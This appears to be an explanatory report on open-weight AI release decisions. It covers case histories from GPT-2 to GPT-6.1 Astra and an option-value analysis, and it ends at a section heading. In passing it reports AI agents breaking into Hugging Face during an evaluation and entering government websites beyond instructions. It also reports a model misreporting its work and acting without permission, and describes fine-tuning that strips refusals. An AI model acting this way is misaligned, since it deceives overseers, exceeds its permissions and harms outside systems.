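# Deciding whether to publish AI model weights when release cannot be undone and time is short

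## Why can published weights not be recalled, and what creates the time pressure?

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's weights so that anyone can download them. The weights are the numbers that a model learns during training and uses to calculate its answers. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, and alter it, without the developer's permission or knowledge. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China have published leading models this way, and Meta and OpenAI have published some of theirs. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight.

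The usual alternative is hosted access, where the weights stay on servers that the developer controls and people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights without the training data or the training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), though newspapers often call these models "open source". The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote that framework with Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights.

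Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. According to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, it takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People use it to teach a model a neglected language or a specialised job, but they can also use it to remove safeguards. Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision at each step. A developer might start with a few outside testers, then add customers through an API, then perhaps open access to everyone.

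### What the developer gives up

With a hosted model, every request passes through machines that the developer controls or rents. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer can check who is using the model, limit how much they use it and block them. The developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, replace the model overnight or switch it off.

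In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later in 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

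In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is dated the same day as the order. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified but obeyed it. If the models had been open-weight, every downloaded copy would have kept working however promptly Anthropic obeyed.

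Once weights are published, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and anyone running their own copy can leave out the developer's filters. Refusals trained into the weights remain, but someone determined to remove them can. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance found in independent tests lasted several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and they note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because, as Tse and colleagues describe, one capable team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

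Safeguards on hosted models fail too. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, and Anthropic concedes that probably no provider can prevent all of them at present. But a provider that hosts its model may notice the abuse, fix the weakness and cut off the account.

### What remains possible afterwards

Taking down a model's download page does not remove the copies people have already made. In 2024, Microsoft researchers deleted the language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after publishing it because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced that it would ban models that imitate real people. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging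 Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Sometimes there is no page to take down. The French company Mistral, for example, released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Removing published weights has some effect for the largest models, because few people can run them at home. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 3.1 needed at least eight specialised processors, worth about $200,000, and NTIA observes that heavily used large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal request has more effect. A takedown can therefore reduce casual use, but it does little against a well-funded group or one in a country whose courts don't cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats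 misuse of open weights as a shared international problem.

**Licence terms** restrain only people who care about complying with them. Meta's licence for Llama prohibits military use, yet researchers linked to China's army used the model. Daily Maverick (2024), carrying a Reuters report, noted that Meta had limited ways of enforcing its terms because the models were public. People also tend to drop the restrictions as they modify a model and upload it under a new name. A licence may still deter a legitimate company with lawyers and customers, but such companies are rarely the users developers fear most.

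A safer new version helps only those who install it. A provider of hosted models can give every user the fix at once, but a publisher of weights depends on thousands of other developers choosing to adopt it. Some of them have built products on the old version, and anyone who wants that version for its flaws will keep it.

**Defensive patches** repair whatever the model could attack and leave the model itself unchanged. They are the most substantial of the four remedies, but how well they work depends on the field. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Somebody then has to write each repair and get it installed. In biology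 the delay could be far longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that capable models might let people turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence takes years even in the best case. He asks for tests before release to settle whether this will be true of future models. If he is right, starting work on a defence on the day the weights are published would be too late.

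### Permanent release and permanent harm

Permanence is a reason against publishing a model's weights only to the extent that the model could do harm. A small model that sorts invoices is as impossible to recall as one that writes working cyberattacks, but nobody will need to recall the invoice model. Amodei, who is not enthusiastic about publishing powerful weights, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

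A decision to publish weights has to account for harm from any version of the model that others can make, for as long as copies last. A developer may assess the model it trained correctly but misjudge what people later turn it into. Tse and colleagues' test for unrestricted release therefore requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for the original model and for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants.

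Hosted models can also cause permanent harm. If someone gets a working attack from a hosted model, they still have it after the model is shut down. Withdrawing a model only prevents further use, which helps a great deal with slow or repeated harms but much less with a single catastrophic one.

### Where the hurry comes from

If waiting were free, a developer in doubt would simply wait. Several pressures make it costly.

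**Rivals' releases** are the most visible source of time pressure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost, and that the shock set off an industry campaign in Washington to defend open weights. People who adopt an open model tend to build tools and fine-tuned versions around it, so a developer that publishes second may find that users have already settled on a rival's model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says that competition and geopolitics discourage any single developer from holding back.

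**Publicly announcing a release date** turns a developer's estimate into a commitment. Z.ai presented its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The announced date for the weights then passed without a release (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), and Z.ai published them on 28 August. OpenAI also delayed a promised open model in 2025, so developers can postpone a release. But a developer that sets a date before finishing its tests limits the time for testing without knowing what the tests will find, and any extension then looks like a failure.

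**A model's lead is short.** Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, count about five months between their company's announcement of Mythos Preview and their finding that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in how people see the model, but the dates are not in dispute. If leads last about that long, three months of testing would use up more than half of one. That time matters both to a developer that wants its model to be the one others build on and to a defender counting on a head start.

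**Customers and investors** push in the same direction, though less visibly. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that closed models now face cheaper competitors that customers can run and adapt themselves. Customers also worry about depending on one supplier, a recurring concern in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and many other companies signed the letter, including the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. It is good evidence of what these firms want from policymakers, but it is not evidence that any investor hurried a particular release, and such pressure would seldom be publicly documented.

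**Defenders may need the tool now**, so delay can hurt people outside the company. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Its security staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face cautions in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident does show that an open model worked for one victim, in analysing one weekend's attack, when hosted models did not. However, GLM-5.2 was already public, so the episode supports having a good open model available more than it supports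 rushing to release the next one.

### What withholding can cost for good

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is true of the weights themselves but less so of the consequences, since publishing a model later does not make up for the months that researchers, hospitals or security teams went without it. Some research on how models work inside also requires the weights and cannot be done through an API.

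Control that passes to a few companies may be even harder to win back. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published warn that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers and creates single points of failure. Many of them sell or finance products that depend on open weights. Closed laboratories also stand to gain from scrutiny of open models, and critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks fear rules that entrench the largest firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Whatever the motives, the June shutdown gives the letter's warning some support. A company that can recall a hosted model can also cut off everyone who depends on it, and in June a government was able to force the company to do so within hours. Businesses that have built their work around one supplier cannot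 easily switch, and publishing the weights later will not bring back rivals that have closed in the meantime.

### The choice in its simplest form

A developer that has finished a model but is unsure how dangerous it is has four options. It can publish now, which delivers the benefits soonest but relies entirely on what it already knows. It can test first and set the release date based on the results, losing some of its lead. It can widen access in steps while withholding the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, starting with security partners and then adding API customers, but it learns from this only if it watches what happens and is willing to stop. Or it can host the model indefinitely, which lets it shut the model off but keeps control concentrated. A developer that chooses any of the last three can still publish later, but it cannot return to them after publishing.

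## What happened when developers announced a release and then waited?

Several developers have announced a model and then held back its weights for a time. The table shows the wait in six well-known cases, from the first public announcement to the day anyone could download the weights.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest size) | OpenAI | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
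| LLaMA | Meta | 24 February 2023 | early March 2023, through a leak | about a week |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 31 March 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 127 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

The length of a wait depends on when the count starts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of open-weight release, gives the same 264 days for GPT-2 but no wait for gpt-oss, because OpenAI formally launched the model and published its weights on the same day. The table counts from a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, four months earlier. Commey also lists Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 as same-day releases, though either company may have spent months testing its model beforehand, a wait that outsiders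 would not have seen.

Because these cases are famous, they can't show how often waiting helps, and Commey gives a similar warning about the five releases in that paper. Companies publicise the delays they are happy to explain. If a developer tests a model, dislikes the results and drops it before announcing it, that case goes uncounted, as does any harm that a delay prevented. But one case is enough to show that something can happen, such as a restricted copy leaking or a test result stopping a launch.

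### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, such as fake news articles and phishing emails. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

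OpenAI consulted outside researchers about releasing GPT-2, but no regulator or outside committee had to approve its decision. In May 2019 it decided to publish the model in growing sizes, with 355 million weights that month, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The company's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits before releasing each larger size.

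The May update also lists factors OpenAI had considered in choosing the next model size to release, including how easily different users could get coherent text from the model, how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI did not say what finding on any of these would stop a release.

During the wait, OpenAI gave the unreleased full model to four research partners and drew up a legal agreement for sharing it. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the model's output after fine-tuning.

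Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. An earlier Cornell study had made the company more cautious. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, not far below the 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples.

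Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to catch much of the fake text while rarely mislabelling human writing.

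OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan. The propaganda experiment and the weak detector did not change it. They may not have been serious enough, but OpenAI had set no threshold beforehand, so it is hard to say what would have changed the plan.

Meanwhile, other groups were catching up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, in some cases by choice. Hugging Face withheld its large version, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of GROVER, a similar model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that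 he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers.

This restraint did not last until November, as others had published larger language models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. The last weeks of the wait can therefore have done little to stop anyone determined to get such a model.

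On the day it published the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Until that day the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse might mean that the full model was harmless or that withholding it had worked. The report also came too early to cover what people did with the full model after its release.

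The wait did not change what OpenAI eventually published, but it led to research that would otherwise have come after the release or not at all. For some months it also influenced how other laboratories handled similar models. People disagreed at the time about whether the wait was worthwhile. According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that withholding the model made its results harder to check, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt.

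### LLaMA: a restriction that lasted about a week

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies and company laboratories could apply for a copy. Meta decided on each application, and successful applicants accepted a licence for non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

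Meta had limited the model to approved researchers, but a leak made it available to everyone after a week. That was too short for the researchers to find and report much that could have influenced a wider release. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence. The leak may have influenced that choice, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers building on its models.

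The year before, Stability AI had offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days, before the planned release.

OpenAI's four partners, by contrast, held the full GPT-2 for months without a known leak, probably in part because OpenAI was dealing with a handful of institutions and Meta with many more applicants. Demand may have mattered too, since far more people wanted a capable language model in 2023 than in 2019.

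These cases point to a weakness in staged releases that give early testers a copy of the weights, because a single careless or defiant tester can leak them. Testers who use the model through an API can still misuse it or describe it to others, but they cannot pass on the weights. A developer that wants to be able to change its mind between stages therefore has good reason to keep early testers on API access, even though some research needs the weights themselves.

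### gpt-oss: two postponements for different reasons

In March 2025 Altman promised that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model, its first open language model since GPT-2. DeepSeek had recently embarrassed American companies by publishing a strong reasoning model. OpenAI again made every decision itself and postponed the release twice.

Altman gave a reason unrelated to safety for the June postponement. He wrote that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time, and that the model would come later in the summer. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) notes that he never explained what the team had done.

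In July he gave a different reason. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week, but now wanted to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, added that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

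Not everyone believed OpenAI's explanation for the July delay. On the day Altman announced it, Moonshot had published Kimi K2, an open-weight model with nearly a trillion weights and strong coding skills. Some people online concluded that OpenAI was afraid of the comparison. Another rumour was that the company had found a serious but unspecified problem just before launch. Gizmodo (2025) reported both stories and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that Kimi was the reason.

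More evidence supports the safety explanation. Before publication, OpenAI tested the model by fine-tuning it toward harmful abilities, as an irreversible release calls for. The commercial explanation rests mainly on a coincidence of dates, and OpenAI's later behaviour does not fit it especially well. Gizmodo suggested that retraining, if OpenAI needed it, could push the launch toward the autumn, but the model appeared about three weeks after the planned date. OpenAI also did not try to match K2's size. Commey notes that the larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a model of K2's size could not do.

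None of this rules out mixed motives. A company worried about safety may also want three more weeks to polish its product, and the rumoured last-minute problem could have been a safety problem. The safety explanation covers only those three weeks. Most of the four months between the promise and the release of the weights went to finishing the model and to the June postponement.

It is hard to say whether the July wait changed anything. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, so the tests did not stop the release. Altman had not said which tests the company would run or what result would lead it to cancel. The wait shows that a developer under heavy competitive pressure can postpone an open model days before launch, without setting a new date, and still publish it within a month.

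### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: eleven days and twelve days

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and opened hosted access at once. It promised the weights by 27 July and published them that day. Offering hosted access first works as a staged release only if the developer might still decide not to publish the weights, and there is little sign that Moonshot was considering that.

Most of what is known about the eleven days concerns Moonshot's computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded that capacity. Krywko points out that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines, so the overload gave the company another reason to keep to its release date.

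On release day, Moonshot published the weights along with a technical report and three pieces of the software it had used in training, according to Yicai's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3模型权重、技术报告* (2026). Yicai's brief article mentions no safety test. Moonshot may well have tested K3 before announcing it, or watched how people used the hosted version. But it is not known to have run any test or made any decision between the announcement and the release that could have stopped the release.

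Logistics would be enough to explain a gap of this length. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), and Moonshot still had to prepare documentation and software. For many users, the wait continued after 27 July. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked specialised processors, so a small hospital that wanted its own copy would have to rent a lot of hardware or wait for a smaller derivative. Commey therefore suggests recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published and when a particular kind of user can run it.

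Moonshot left nearly the same gap with K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October and published as open weights on 4 November. It removed cyberattack material from the training data to try to make the model less useful to attackers, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot must have made that safety decision before or during training, not in the twelve days after the launch. Two waits of almost equal length look more like a routine than like reviews that ended when the reviewers were satisfied, though two cases are limited evidence.

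Z.ai let its announced release date for GLM-5.3 pass because of the model's hacking skills, which shows that a developer can reconsider a release even during a short wait. Its wait was only two or three days longer than Moonshot's, but unlike Moonshot, Z.ai treated the date as movable.

### Hosted models that were delayed, dropped or withdrawn in 2026

A developer has less need to wait before launching a hosted model, because it can still withdraw the model afterward. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it did so under a government order it opposed, so the shutdown is poor evidence of how a company acts on its own test results. Both models later returned to service.

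OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

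OpenAI's policy required it to slow down development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily. Over the next few weeks, the company ran more tests, moved testing into isolated environments, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes some of these changes to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents had carried out during an evaluation.

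On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the extra tests had confirmed the suspicion that Astra met the critical threshold. It was the first model to do so. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that Astra had discovered and combined two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing, and that OpenAI was notifying the software's maintainers of both.

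This wait clearly changed the release. OpenAI launched the model later in September as GPT-6 Astra, but planned to give only a small group of testers its strongest cyber features. It warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work and conceded that the limits would also keep some defenders from fixing weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it had a commercial reason to get these features to customers as well as a safety reason to choose those customers carefully.

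A developer of open weights could not have split the release this way, because anyone who has the weights can try to train away the limits. Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, is probably the nearest equivalent, but it also removes the ability for defenders. Astra's timeline also helps in judging the short Chinese gaps. OpenAI needed a few days of testing to raise the alarm and less than four weeks to confirm it. Eleven days would therefore be enough for a first warning about hacking skills, provided that someone ran the tests and could still move the date, but not for a study of how a model affects society, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* puts at several weeks to years.

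In late September OpenAI went further and cancelled a release. It had been preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October, and the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was also less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making later models safer instead.

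News outlets differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model's release or cancelled it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. The *Journal*'s account, which draws on an interview with Jain, supports the view that the release was cancelled.

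The timing was convenient for OpenAI, which made the announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show it could be held accountable. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Still, the company named specific faults and gave up a more capable product because of them. Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a developer stopping a release because of test results, and OpenAI would have been able to withdraw the model after releasing it.

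OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it could easily do without it. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. Customers had something new to use, and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable still. OpenAI was in a weaker position in July 2025 with gpt-oss, which was already late and was the only open model it had to offer.

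## What is it worth to wait before an irreversible decision?

In the 1970s economists worked out how to value waiting before an irreversible decision, using the example of wild land. An owner who builds on the land cannot restore it, but one who waits can still build next year. The usual method is to estimate the average returns from building and from never building, then choose the option with the higher return. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method favours building too much if the owner will learn more about the land's value before the next decision. Henry (1974) studied the same problem in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, and economists now credit the result to all three.

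Waiting can be valuable because it lets an owner build if the news is good and refrain if it is bad. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives an example. A project costs 1 and will pay back either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. It earns zero on average, so under the usual analysis, which treats the choice as now or never, investing is no better or worse than walking away. But an investor who can learn the result first will pay the 1 only in the good case, and so has an even chance of earning 1. Waiting raises the average profit from zero to one half, minus the cost of the delay.

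Let B be how much more the irreversible act will turn out to be worth than not acting, and let E be the average over all possible outcomes.

- Deciding before learning B is worth max(E[B], 0), the better of the average result and nothing.
- Deciding after learning B is worth E[max(B, 0)], the average of the better choice in each case.

Deciding after learning more is never worth less than deciding before, and it is worth more whenever the new information could change the decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that this does not depend on disliking risk. Even someone who cares only about average outcomes gains by keeping the choice open.

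Waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never advised against all irreversible acts. Irreversibility reduces the benefit of acting now, but acting now is still best if enough benefit remains. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit to a project only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

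### Quasi-option value and investment options

Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping a choice open because one will learn something before having to make it. Traeger defines it as a difference between two values of postponing:

quasi-option value = value of postponing with learning − value of postponing without learning

Quasi-option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information. But it measures only what learning adds once someone has decided to wait, so a positive value does not by itself justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to clear up this confusion. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had disputed that quasi-option value must be positive, and they attributed his objection to confusing it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. They agreed with him that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately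 and add it to a finished analysis. It comes from an analysis that includes the later decision from the start.

Whether to wait also depends on what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is what the chance to act later would be worth if no new information arrived. Acting now is best only if its net value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1995) draw a similar idea from finance in *The New Option View of Investment*. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. In their account, a firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which it uses up when it builds.

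In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price is equally likely to move permanently to $150 or $50. At 10% interest, building now earns $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm loses the first year's sales, so being able to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

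The $86 is the Dixit-Pindyck option value, which is the best the firm can do when it may wait minus the best it can do when it must choose now or never. Fisher argued that this was the same as quasi-option value. Traeger extends a 2005 correction by two other economists and shows that the two can differ, because the Dixit-Pindyck value subtracts what the firm could have earned by acting at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the simpler guide to action, since a firm should wait whenever it is above zero. Quasi-option value better shows how much of the gain comes from learning.

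### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and estimates a 0.15 probability that it is dangerous. Publishing the weights is worth +100 if the model is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, and never publishing them is worth 0. These numbers are invented, and the values represent benefits and harms to everyone, which may be very different from what the developer gains or loses.

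Release now: 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25

If the developer must choose now between publishing and never publishing, then, it should publish. But suppose it could first run a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The delay would reduce the value of a safe release from 100 to 90. If the developer publishes only a model that passes, it publishes a safe model with probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 and a dangerous one with probability 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045.

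Test first: 0.765 × 90 − 0.045 × 400 = 50.85

Testing first is worth about twice as much as releasing now. We can estimate how much of this comes from learning by supposing that the developer waits just as long, runs no test and then publishes.

Wait without learning: 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 = 16.5

The quasi-option value is the difference, 50.85 − 16.5 = 34.35. This is the 42 gained because the test removes 70% of an expected harm of 60, minus the 7.65 lost because it blocks 10% of an expected benefit of 76.5.

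The simple option value here is 16.5, because a developer that postponed and learned nothing would still do better to publish than not. The developer should test first under Traeger's rule, since 34.35 + 16.5 = 50.85 exceeds the 25 from releasing now. The Dixit-Pindyck value, which is the net gain from being able to wait, is 50.85 − 25 = 25.85.

Testing remains the better choice until the delay removes about 44 of the original 100. As a rough guide, if the benefit of a safe release shrank evenly to nothing over five months, about the length of the lead in the GLM-5.3 case, it would fall by 10 in about two weeks and by 44 in nine to ten weeks. Most models stay useful for longer than their lead lasts, which would allow more time, but a developer that cares mainly about being first might lose most of its own benefit sooner.

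If the loss from delay is still 10, testing first is better than releasing immediately as long as the test catches more than about 27% of dangerous models. A test that misses most dangerous models can therefore be worth running, provided that the developer does not treat a pass as proof of safety. Even with the test that catches 70% of dangerous models, about one in 18 of the models that pass would be dangerous.

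### What if the developer learns nothing?

Waiting has quasi-option value only if someone learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, states that if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". In the example, a developer that waits without testing gets 16.5 instead of 25. Moonshot's eleven-day wait with Kimi K3 had no quasi-option value if nobody was testing or watching the model.

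The developer must also be willing to act on what it learns. If it will publish regardless of the test result, it accepts the drawbacks of delay without improving its release decision. It might still use the findings to warn people or prepare defences, which the example leaves out. OpenAI set no threshold for stopping the GPT-2 release, so it is hard to tell how much quasi-option value that wait had.

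If the probability of danger were only 3%, most of the models that this test flagged would be safe, and publishing a flagged model would still be worth slightly more than nothing on average. The developer should therefore publish whatever the test shows, and should not delay the release to run it. A more accurate test might still be worth the delay.

### Some facts come only from release

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive whether or not anyone built on it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, where one has to act to find out. For example, a company has to drill to learn whether there is oil under the seabed off California, but biologists can study whether a region's plants have medicinal uses without clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development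 can provide the information.

A developer can fine-tune its own model towards harmful abilities and measure the result before publishing the weights, but it cannot find out privately how many criminals will use the model, what thousands of strangers will build with it, or whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it. Anyone who thinks these are the main unknowns has reason to doubt that more months of private testing would help much.

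But it also matters how much one has to release to find out. An oil company drills an exploratory well before it builds a production platform. The nearest equivalents for a model are offering hosted access and publishing a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Both are imperfect substitutes, because users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights to remove the safeguards, and a small model may lack the dangerous ability. Still, either could show how much demand there is and what people try to do with the model.

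What a developer learns from publishing a model's full weights comes too late to change that decision and can only help with later models. This learning is therefore a good reason to publish when the possible harm is small enough to survive and many similar decisions lie ahead, but not when the first mistake could be catastrophic.

The original result is also clearest when the choice is all or nothing. According to Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value*, some of the conclusions need modifying when one can choose how much to develop. Publishing a particular set of weights is close to all or nothing, but in a staged release the developer learns something different and gives up a different amount of control at each step, so it has to value each step separately.

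### Withholding can be irreversible too

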